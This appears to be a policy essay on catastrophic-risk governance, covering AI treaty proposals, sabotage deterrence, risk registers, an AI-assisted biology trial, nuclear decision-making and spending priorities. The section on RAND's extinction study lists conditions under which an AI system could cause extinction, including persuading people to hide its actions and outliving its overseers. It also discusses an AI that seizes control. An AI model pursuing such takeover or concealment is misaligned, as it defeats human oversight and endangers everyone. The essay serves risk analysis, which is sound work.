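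Governments may not have thirty years to reach an agreement on AI. The superpowers also became vulnerable to each other by building large arsenals, and an AI agreement should prevent that kind of race. Some campaigners therefore want to try the bolder approach of 1946 again. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an international organisation that would give every signatory a say in how fast the most advanced AI develops. It acknowledges that governments would first have to agree on the risks, build trust and settle their concerns about sovereignty, which were also the obstacles in 1946.

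### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think states could restrain one another without a treaty. In Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals of a country racing to superintelligence might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to race.

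The proposal has the advantage of needing no inspectors, trust or signatures, and its supporters can argue that it describes what rivals would do anyway. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 show that governments will attack a weapons programme before it produces a weapon.

Those strikes also show where the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation only after an attack, whereas the AI version threatens an attack on a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, so rivals must judge from outside how close the project is to success.

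A state could easily be wrong about whether a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is, and that spies would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases but also in 10% of the others. Only 32% of alarms would be correct, so if each alarm led to an attack, about two attacks in three would hit a project that posed no such danger.

There may also be no clear threshold for an attack. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI increases continuously. A government could stay just below the level that would provoke an attack, and its rivals could disagree about whether it had crossed that level. Sabotage might also only delay a developer that kept copies of its work elsewhere.

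Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes two arguments that bear on the proposal. Sarah Kreps thinks much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before very advanced AI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. A policy of threatened sabotage would make each miscalculation more dangerous. James Fearon argues that such AI will not end countries' vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI could still deter an attack, so it would have less reason to risk nuclear war by bombing a rival's data centre.

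Governments may still resort to sabotage if they have nothing better. But sabotage depends on the same knowledge that a verification system would supply, and governments would be acting under much worse conditions.

### Where the agreements stand at the end of 2026

Before it lapsed in February, New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Baker ranks its verification system among the strongest, with no known major failure, so undetected cheating didn't end the treaty. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) reports that Russia justified suspending the treaty in 2023 by accusing the United States of seeking its strategic defeat, and that China broke off arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. No agreement has replaced the treaty, although the United States and Russia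 hold over 90% of the world's roughly 12,200 nuclear weapons.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a step towards rewarding countries for sharing information. Under it, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations, so that countries which share dangerous pathogens can expect something in return. But the annex that will set out the details is unfinished. For now, a government that shares a new pathogen takes a risk without knowing whether it will be rewarded.

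The newest arrangements for AI are voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could still be valuable, particularly if the findings became public, but the accord doesn't apply to developers in China.

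Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and it sets no limits that either could verify. Its best precedent is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which also set no limits but gave the two sides a way to explain an accident.

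### The case against global regimes

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a global AI regulator would be unworkable and dangerous. Many governments would refuse to join, as over 30 did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, and others would sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Countries that complied would then be vulnerable to those that didn't. Effective enforcement would require constant surveillance of research everywhere, and a body with that much power could lead to global tyranny. He prefers continuous communication between governments, informal standards, and networks of professional bodies that can adapt quickly.

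His predictions about politics have held up well since 2023. No major power has accepted a binding limit on its most advanced AI, and the arrangements of September 2026 look much more like his proposals than like the Baruch Plan. His warning about surveillance is also fair, and Baker and colleagues partly share it. They would confine verification to very large computing projects, protect confidential data, and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

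His technical argument is less convincing. He says controls on computing power would fail because people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. People can run and modify small models that way, but companies train the most advanced models on many thousands of specialised chips. His landmine example also supports partial agreements more than he suggests, because the countries that joined the treaty have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, and each mine destroyed was a gain. His objection to partial agreements is much stronger for a danger that a single country outside the agreement could cause.

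Informal cooperation has the same weakness. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a professional standard will not prevent it, even if every other developer follows the standard. Thierer's approach is the better choice if AI disasters stay small enough to learn from, but it is inadequate if the first serious one might be irreversible.

### Judging a proposed "IAEA for AI"

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. He suggests genetic engineering governance as a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

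| Question | What the IAEA has | Warning sign in an AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors count? | Uranium and plutonium | "AI systems", with no measurable unit |
| How much is too much? | Significant quantities | A fixed compute limit that nobody has to update |
| Can they search undeclared sites? | Yes, where the Additional Protocol applies | Visits to declared data centres only |
| Will they find a violation in time? | A goal of about a month for the most dangerous material | Inspections further apart than a training run lasts |
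| What about copies? | Not a problem for uranium | No rule on releasing or securing weights |
| Why would a country that is behind join? | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | It gives up its own project and gets nothing |
| Who punishes a violator? | The Security Council, after the IAEA reports | A leading AI power can veto its own punishment |
| What stops abuse? | Escorted inspections and confidentiality rules | Inspectors can copy model weights |

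How to punish violations is the hardest question to answer. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either country could block action against itself under a copy of the nuclear arrangement. An agreement between them would have to rely on something else, such as each side's right to resume its own development if the other cheats.

An agency could visit every declared data centre with more than 10,000 chips once every 180 days, on a random date. This scheme has a clear unit of inspection and might be affordable. But a forbidden 90-day training run would have only a 50% chance of overlapping with a visit, and a country could avoid even that risk by using an undeclared site, as Iraq did in its nuclear weapons programme. The agency would therefore mostly inspect countries and companies that were complying. Permanent sensors at declared sites and the right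 to search elsewhere would fix much of this.

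## Accounting for risks that feed each other

An inspectorate for AI would join other institutions that each watch one kind of danger. These institutions often work from a risk register, which lists dangers with an estimate for each and the name of whoever must deal with it. RAND's 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security covered six hazards, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A register works well when hazards are separate, but AI also affects nuclear, pandemic and climate risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks.

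### Counting a pandemic twice, or not at all

Suppose specialists estimate a 2% chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century, and a tenth of that risk (0.2 percentage points) comes from AI assistance. They estimate a 3% chance of any other AI catastrophe.

| Who counts the AI-assisted pandemic | Pandemic register | AI register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both registers | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
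| Neither register | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| The pandemic register only | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Simple addition is accurate enough here. If the 2% and 3% risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.94%.

The gap between 4.8% and 5.2% is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it grows with the share of engineered-pandemic risk that comes through AI. If that share were half, counting it twice would give 6% and leaving it out would give 4%.

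Omitting a risk is probably more dangerous than counting it twice. Double counting may lead two offices to prepare for the same attack. When a risk is omitted, health officials may assume that AI companies are blocking dangerous requests, while the companies assume that DNA suppliers are checking orders.

### Assigning each risk once

A workable rule is to ask whether people had lost control of an AI system before the harm began. If they had, the risk belongs in the AI register, whatever weapon the system used. If they hadn't, it belongs in the register for the hazard that does the damage. The other register should also list the risk and who must act on it, but the total should count it only once.

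| Scenario | Where the probability goes | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist designs a virus with a chatbot's help | Pandemic | The chatbot's developer |
| An escaped AI agent has a virus made and released | AI | Health agencies and DNA suppliers |
| A president orders a launch after a faulty AI warning | Nuclear | The warning system's supplier |
| Data centres run on coal power | Climate | AI companies |

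Any rule that assigns each scenario to exactly one category would produce the same total. This rule is useful because it separates loss of control from misuse, and the two call for different safeguards.

AI's share of the risk is the part that would disappear without AI. If AI helped in a tenth of successful attacks but half of those attackers would have succeeded anyway, AI would account for a twentieth of the risk. Shares calculated this way can overlap. If an attack needs both a chatbot's advice and a careless DNA supplier, removing either would prevent it, so the whole attack is included in both shares and adding them would count it twice.

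The 17 threats named by the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health show how both mistakes could arise. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons as a malicious use of AI, and AI's use of nuclear weapons as a cause of nuclear war. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* lists "natural pandemics" as a separate threat and mentions AI-made biological weapons under AI. That leaves no obvious place for a pathogen that a state laboratory engineered without AI. Overlapping descriptions don't prove that the commission's figures overlap, but anyone adding the figures should check.

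### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Assigning a risk to one register doesn't explain how AI changes its size. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that is common in American national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the actors who might cause harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm. These can change even when the hazard remains. For example, the polio virus still exists, but vaccination has greatly reduced the number of people it can infect and its opportunities to spread.

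AI can increase all three terms. It can help more people attempt an attack, and in some scenarios an AI system becomes a threat itself. It can leave institutions more vulnerable by making them depend on complex software that nobody fully understands. It can also worsen the consequences by making events move faster than people can respond.

Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year to start a pandemic, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success would kill ten million people on average. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If AI raised all three figures by half, the expected toll would rise to about 340,000. Three specialists who each studied one figure would report a 50% increase, although the risk had more than tripled.

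### What multiplication hides

The Federation warns that its formula is a rule of thumb rather than a literal equation, partly because attackers adapt. Suppose half of all attackers buy DNA from one supplier and half from another, and the first supplier begins catching every dangerous order. If the attackers who would have used it all switch to the second supplier, the risk stays the same, even though the formula would seem to imply that it halves.

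The number of attempted attacks and their chance of success can also rise together. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to stall or continue. If it stalls, there are two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. If it continues, there are ten, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.26 a year, the average of 0.02 and 0.5 across the two futures. Multiplying the average number of attempts (six) by the average chance of success (3%) gives 0.18, which is too low.

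Loss of control is especially hard to fit into the formula, because weak oversight of an AI system is a vulnerability and may also be what allows the system to become a threat. An analyst who raised both the threat and vulnerability terms because of the same weak oversight would count it twice, this time within a single register.

Some disasters happen without an attacker. The Federation discusses normal accident theory, which holds that we should expect serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in surprising ways and fail faster than operators can diagnose the problem. A rival theory, based on organisations such as air traffic control, holds that discipline and constant learning can keep dangerous systems safe. There is less reason for that optimism with AI, because many separate organisations run it and competition makes them hurry. For accidents, it's usually better to use the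 fault trees that reactor engineers use than to invent a "threat" to fill the first term.

### AI and biology: the novice trial

Experiments can partly answer how much AI helps someone make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest randomised trial of novices doing this kind of work in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers.

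The participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This null result is weak. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

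Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

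If AI multiplied every attacker's chance of success by 1.4, it would account for about 29% of successful attacks. That share would be 62% at the top of the range and zero at the bottom, so the trial can't show whether a tenth is reasonable. Its participants also had an equipped laboratory with the right materials in its inventory, whereas attackers would have to obtain everything and combine the steps into one project.

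The results don't show what newer models can do, or how much AI helps trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. But the findings are good evidence against assuming that a model's high score on a biology test means a beginner using it will be equally skilled in the lab.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful (Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk*, 2026). Anthropic noted that such work could also lead to better vaccines. The blocked request is relevant to the threat term because it is some evidence about attempts, but it doesn't show whether the person could have succeeded.

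### AI and nuclear decisions

According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers judged in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because nuclear command systems have strong protections against outside interference. They thought this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system broke into it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely ever to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There are good reasons to expect this, since leaders want to keep control of their most powerful weapons, and a country whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little from retaliating within seconds. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to allow retaliation if its leaders were dead, but by most accounts a human crew still had to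 make the final decision.

The essay also concludes, more worryingly, that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through causes that include arms racing and miscalculation. A president can keep sole authority over launch and still rely on an AI system's summary of what the enemy is doing. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke therefore consider AI used around nuclear weapons and against them, as well as inside their command systems, and describe six ways AI could raise the risk of escalation.

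AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide how to respond to a missile warning. If missiles will arrive in 15 minutes and officers need eight to assess the warning, leaders have seven left to decide. An AI system that assessed it in three minutes would leave them 12. But if AI also helped the attacker hide the launch for the first five minutes, leaders would again have seven, and they would depend on the machine's assessment.

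People may also stop questioning a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and officers catch 99% of them. On average, one false alarm gets through every 100 years. Now suppose a better system gives a false alarm only once every ten years, but its officers grow complacent and catch just 80%. One then gets through every 50 years, twice as often as before, even though the system gives a tenth as many false alarms. Realistic drills that sometimes include convincing false warnings would help prevent this.

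The Lancet Commission counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one every three years, so people can miscalculate without AI. A risk register should assess how much AI adds to that danger, but there is little evidence yet for putting a number on it.

### AI's electricity use

The link between AI and climate change is easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the growth.

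If each terawatt-hour produced 0.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the 2030 figure would mean about 380 million tonnes a year, just under 1% of today's emissions of 40 billion tonnes. Emissions at that rate would total about 9.5 billion tonnes over 25 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so the extra warming would be about 0.004°C. Ten times the electricity use would add about 0.04°C.

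AI could cut more emissions than it produces by helping engineers run power grids, design batteries and reduce waste in factories. A 1% cut in other emissions would be enough to offset AI's own. But these savings depend on people using AI for these purposes. AI can also raise emissions by helping companies find oil and by making production cheaper, which can lead people to produce more.

On these figures, data centres' electricity use has little effect on the chance of a climate catastrophe, so it doesn't need a separate entry in the AI register as an existential risk. It still deserves attention from energy planners, because data centres can strain a local grid or keep a coal plant open.

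### Climate change and war as stressors

Climate change and conflict can also make other catastrophes harder to prevent or survive, even when the threats themselves have not become more dangerous. Polio returned to Syria in 2013, after 14 years without a case, when civil war disrupted vaccination.

Analysts should record such an effect under the defence it weakens. Suppose the response to a new pandemic fails 10% of the time in peace and 20% during a major war, and a major war is under way one year in five. The average failure rate is then 12%. The pandemic register should use 12% and list war as the reason for the extra two points. The nuclear register should not include those two points again.

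The same applies to food. If half the world's harvest were lost after a nuclear war, cereal stocks would cover the shortfall for about seven months, but for less than four if years of drought had already halved the stocks. The extra deaths belong in the nuclear register, though better irrigation might be the cheapest way to prevent them.

Rivalry over AI could be a stressor too. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that as AI drives international competition, it could become harder to respond to another pandemic or to climate change. This is plausible because governments share less data when they treat each other's scientists as a security threat. However, the effect of AI rivalry is hard to separate from that of older rivalries over trade and territory.

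### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of May 2025, examined the most extreme form of these connections. As its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

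| Route | What they found | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not enough for extinction, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and too little soot |
| Pathogens | Plausible, if AI combined several pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A few hundred million tonnes of very potent greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable | Making and hiding that much gas |

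A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND's researchers thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to find and kill the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route. They also noted that combining methods would make extinction easier. For instance, an AI system could launch nuclear weapons at the places that had escaped a pandemic.

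In the study, geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would help. The project would have to stay secret, which seems especially difficult. In 2018 scientists detected roughly 10,000 extra tonnes a year of emissions of a banned refrigerant gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A 1% leak from a stockpile of 300 million tonnes of a similar gas would release three million tonnes. Detecting the gas wouldn't guarantee that governments could stop the project, but it would give them a chance.

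The team concluded that an AI system would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction:

- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
- It can keep running after the people who maintain it are gone.

Vermeer thinks someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures would make people safer even if no AI system ever tried to harm them.

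The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign organisation, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study gives no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people can already imagine. It also points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had gained control could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next.

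This reply identifies a limit of the study. Examining three routes can't rule out a fourth, and a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, so the comparison works only for an AI system that has acquired similar power. Explaining how it would do so is much of the problem. One commenter on the reply similarly said that a critic of the study should be able to name at least one other method.

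A register can accommodate both views by including an entry for routes that nobody has described, since leaving it out would amount to an estimate of zero. The estimate for this entry would be a guess, so officials should keep it separate from the better-supported ones.

### How to enter AI's benefits

AI can also reduce the older risks. It might spot an outbreak sooner, speed up vaccine design or help inspectors search satellite images. The calculation should include these benefits, but each should lower only the risks it affects. If AI-designed vaccines reduce two kinds of pandemic risk, for example, the estimates for those two should fall and the rest should stay the same.

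| Risk this century | Without the vaccines | With the vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Loss of control over AI | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Total | 6.0% | 5.4% |

An AI company might want to subtract the 0.6-point benefit from its own entry and report a risk of 2.4%. If the pandemic register also showed the improvement, the benefit would count twice and the total would fall to 4.8%. Even if the total were right, the 2.4% would mislead readers into thinking that loss of control had become less likely, when vaccines don't help people correct or stop an AI system.

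The company should also receive credit only for benefits that depend on the risky system. If a specialised biology model that cannot act on its own could provide 0.5 of the 0.6 points, a powerful autonomous agent would add only 0.1, and society could have most of the benefit without the agent's risk.

Some uses of AI both reduce and increase the same risk. A system that found mobile missile launchers in satellite images would make it harder to cheat on an arms treaty. It would also help an enemy destroy the launchers in a surprise attack, which might tempt their owner to fire first in a crisis. The nuclear register should list these effects separately, because governments may be able to keep one and limit the other. For example, they could agree to count launchers on a few fixed days each year instead of tracking them continuously.

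## Dividing effort among the four risks

A government deciding where to spend its next dollar can best compare the risks by marginal cost-effectiveness, the harm averted by the next unit of money or effort. It can't make that decision from a risk register alone, even one without gaps or double counting. The largest risk may already receive so much money that a little more would change nothing, while a smaller one may have almost nobody working on it.

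### What the next dollar buys

People who compare causes usually split marginal cost-effectiveness into three factors:

harm averted per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

- Scale is the harm averted by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases spending.

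Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and gives the harm averted per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters a lot because budgets differ widely. An extra $1 million raises a $10 million budget by 10% but a $10 billion budget by only 0.01%.

Current spending is hard to estimate, and the available figures cover different things. Climate change receives by far the most. The research group Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, much of it for solar farms and electric vehicles that also earn or save their owners money. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that pandemic preparedness needed $31.1 billion a year and was at least $10.5 billion short, which implies that about $20 billion was being spent. The United States budgets roughly $2.5 billion a year for nuclear non-proliferation, so $4 billion is a reasonable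 guess for the world total.

Nobody publishes a figure for total spending on preventing loss of control over AI, partly because companies don't separate this work from making their products reliable. The example below uses $0.5 billion a year, which could easily be several times too low. Philanthropists have favoured AI more than governments have. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had by then given $196 million for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

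### One allocation under two sets of probabilities

This estimate assumes that the four risks are equally tractable, and that a permanent 1% increase in annual spending on a risk removes 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million a year would raise the $0.5 billion spent on AI risk by 0.2%, which would remove 0.02% of that risk. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, the reduction is 0.002 percentage points, or 20,000 chances in a billion.

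| Risk | Assumed spending per year | Ord's probability | Chances in a billion removed by $1 million a year | Superforecasters' probability | Chances in a billion removed by $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.5 billion | 10% | 20,000 | 2.13% | 4,260 |
| Pandemics | $20 billion | 3.3% | 167 | 1.8% | 90 |
| Nuclear war | $4 billion | 0.1% | 25 | 4% | 1,000 |
| Climate change | $2,000 billion | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5 |

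The pandemic rows sum the risks from natural and engineered pathogens. The tournament produced no comparable figure for climate change, so the table uses 1%, RAND's upper limit on the probability of warming above 4°C. The two forecasts define catastrophe differently, so figures can be compared only within a column.

Superforecasters estimate that nuclear war is almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The next dollar would still do about four times as much good if spent on AI risk, because AI risk receives an eighth as much money.

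We assume the risks are equally tractable only for convenience. We know how to build vaccine factories, but nobody has shown that they can reliably control an AI system more capable than people. The next table shows how far each risk leads another, and whether their order would stay the same if the trailing risk were ten times as tractable as the leading one.

| Comparison | With Ord's figures | With the superforecasters' figures |
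|---|---|---|
| AI and pandemics | AI leads 120 times; survives | AI leads 47 times; survives |
| AI and nuclear war | AI leads 800 times; survives | AI leads 4 times; reverses |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Pandemics lead 7 times; reverses | Nuclear war leads 11 times; barely survives |
| Climate change and the next lowest | Climate trails 500 times; survives | Climate trails 180 times; survives |

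In both columns, AI ranks above pandemics and climate change ranks last. Whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends on whose probabilities one believes. An error in the spending figures has the same effect as an error in tractability, so if the world spends $5 billion a year on preventing loss of control of AI, nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters' figures.

Climate change comes last mainly because of the $2 trillion, but the calculation leaves out the benefits of preventing heat deaths, floods and crop failures that fall short of a global catastrophe. Those benefits are most of the reason for cutting emissions.

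### Counting only people alive now

Many arguments about existential risk give great weight to people who haven't been born. To test how much these arguments depend on them, we can count only the deaths in the catastrophe itself, with a world population of 8 billion. The calculation assumes that Ord's catastrophes kill everyone, which overstates the toll because some leave people alive but powerless, and that the superforecasters' catastrophes kill exactly a tenth, the minimum under their definition. The cost per life is the money spent over the whole period divided by the expected number of lives saved.

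| Risk | Ord's figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $625 | $22,000 |
| Pandemics | $75,000 | $1 million |
| Nuclear war | $500,000 | $93,000 |
| Climate change, worst cases only | $250 million | $185 million |

Counting only people alive today would perhaps double these costs, since many of them will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they judge safety rules. Even so, extra spending on AI, pandemics and nuclear war meets that standard under both sets of probabilities. If tractability were ten times lower, spending on pandemics would be borderline using the superforecasters' figures, and spending on the other two would still meet the standard.

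The order within each column hasn't changed, because each column assumes the same death toll for every risk. Counting future generations can change the order when the death tolls differ. For example, one project might lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, while another lowers the chance of a war killing a fifth of humanity by ten in a million. The first saves 8,000 present lives on average and the second 16,000, so someone who counts only present people should prefer the second. If humanity would recover from the war, the projects are equally good when extinction would also prevent 8 billion future lives, about the number of people alive today. Anyone who expects more future lives than that, and gives them the same weight as present lives, should prefer the first project.

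The case for spending more on these risks holds even without counting the interests of future generations, but those interests are often needed to justify putting preventing extinction ahead of preventing smaller catastrophes. Of the four risks, nuclear war would lose the most priority under a focus on extinction, because it is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone.

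### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The calculations so far treat each risk separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the projects are large enough to affect how much a society can consume.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Society would permanently give up to 40% of its consumption to avert either one, and averting each costs 35%. Both projects therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a society that has paid for one has only 65% of its consumption left, so a further cut hurts more. The second project is then worth only 33% of what remains, but costs 35%. Society does best by averting exactly one catastrophe, although averting both would still be better than doing nothing.

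For the general case, they write wᵢ for the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert catastrophe i, and τᵢ for the share it would actually have to give up. The symbol η measures risk aversion, or how sharply an extra dollar gains in value as people get poorer. For η above 1, they convert benefits and costs into utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1  and  Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

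Society should then choose the set S of catastrophes to avert that makes V as large as possible:

V = (1 + sum of Bᵢ over S) ÷ (product of (1 + Kᵢ) over S)

Benefits add while costs multiply, so each extra project needs a larger benefit to be worth doing. Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η = 2, averting a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%, so B is 0.050 and K is 0.042. Averting only that catastrophe gives V = 1.050 ÷ 1.042, or about 1.008, which exceeds the value of 1 for doing nothing.

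The best set, however, contains the virus, both kinds of terrorism, floods and storms, whose benefits add up to 0.451. Adding climate raises the top of the fraction from 1.451 to 1.501 (3.4%) but raises the bottom by 4.2%. V falls, so the rule excludes climate, which would have passed alone. With η = 4, climate joins the set, while bioterrorism and storms drop out. Climate joins because it is rare but severe in the model, and a more risk-averse society cares more about severity.

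Picking the best project first and then the next best can also fail. In another of their examples, one catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Averting the first alone gives V = 1.33, the highest value for any single choice. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the other two gives 1.41.

Martin and Pindyck stress that their numbers are rough, and AI isn't on their list. The effect disappears when η equals 1 and is tiny when the total cost is small. Half a billion dollars of extra AI safety research is less than a thousandth of 1% of the world economy, so a government can judge it by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if a permanent ban on advanced AI cost society a tenth of its future consumption, it would change how much people could afford to spend on every other danger.

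### Weitzman's fat tails

The model also works only if catastrophes aren't too extreme, since otherwise expected welfare has no finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change might violate this condition. In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose each step up in severity does ten times as much damage. If each step is also twenty times less likely, it adds half as much expected harm as the one before, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total has no limit.

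Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we can't rule out a fat tail, where the probability of a catastrophe falls slowly as its severity increases, because we have to learn the shape of the distribution from limited data. Data are scarcest on very rare outcomes, so the tail stays fat even after scientists have learned all they can from the evidence. He concluded in his "dismal theorem" that society's expected loss may be unlimited, in which case standard cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

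Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the fatness of the tail and people's aversion to risk. The theorem requires the loss of the last bit of consumption to be infinitely bad. People don't behave as if it were, since they accept small chances of death for modest benefits, such as when they cross a road. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

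Economists still disagree about the practical lesson. The Intercept reports that Joseph Stiglitz, Nicholas Stern and Charlotte Taylor consider models of Nordhaus's type "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk". Their criticism can be right even if all possible losses are finite. For example, a climate policy designed around 3°C of warming may be much too weak if there is a 5% chance of 6°C.

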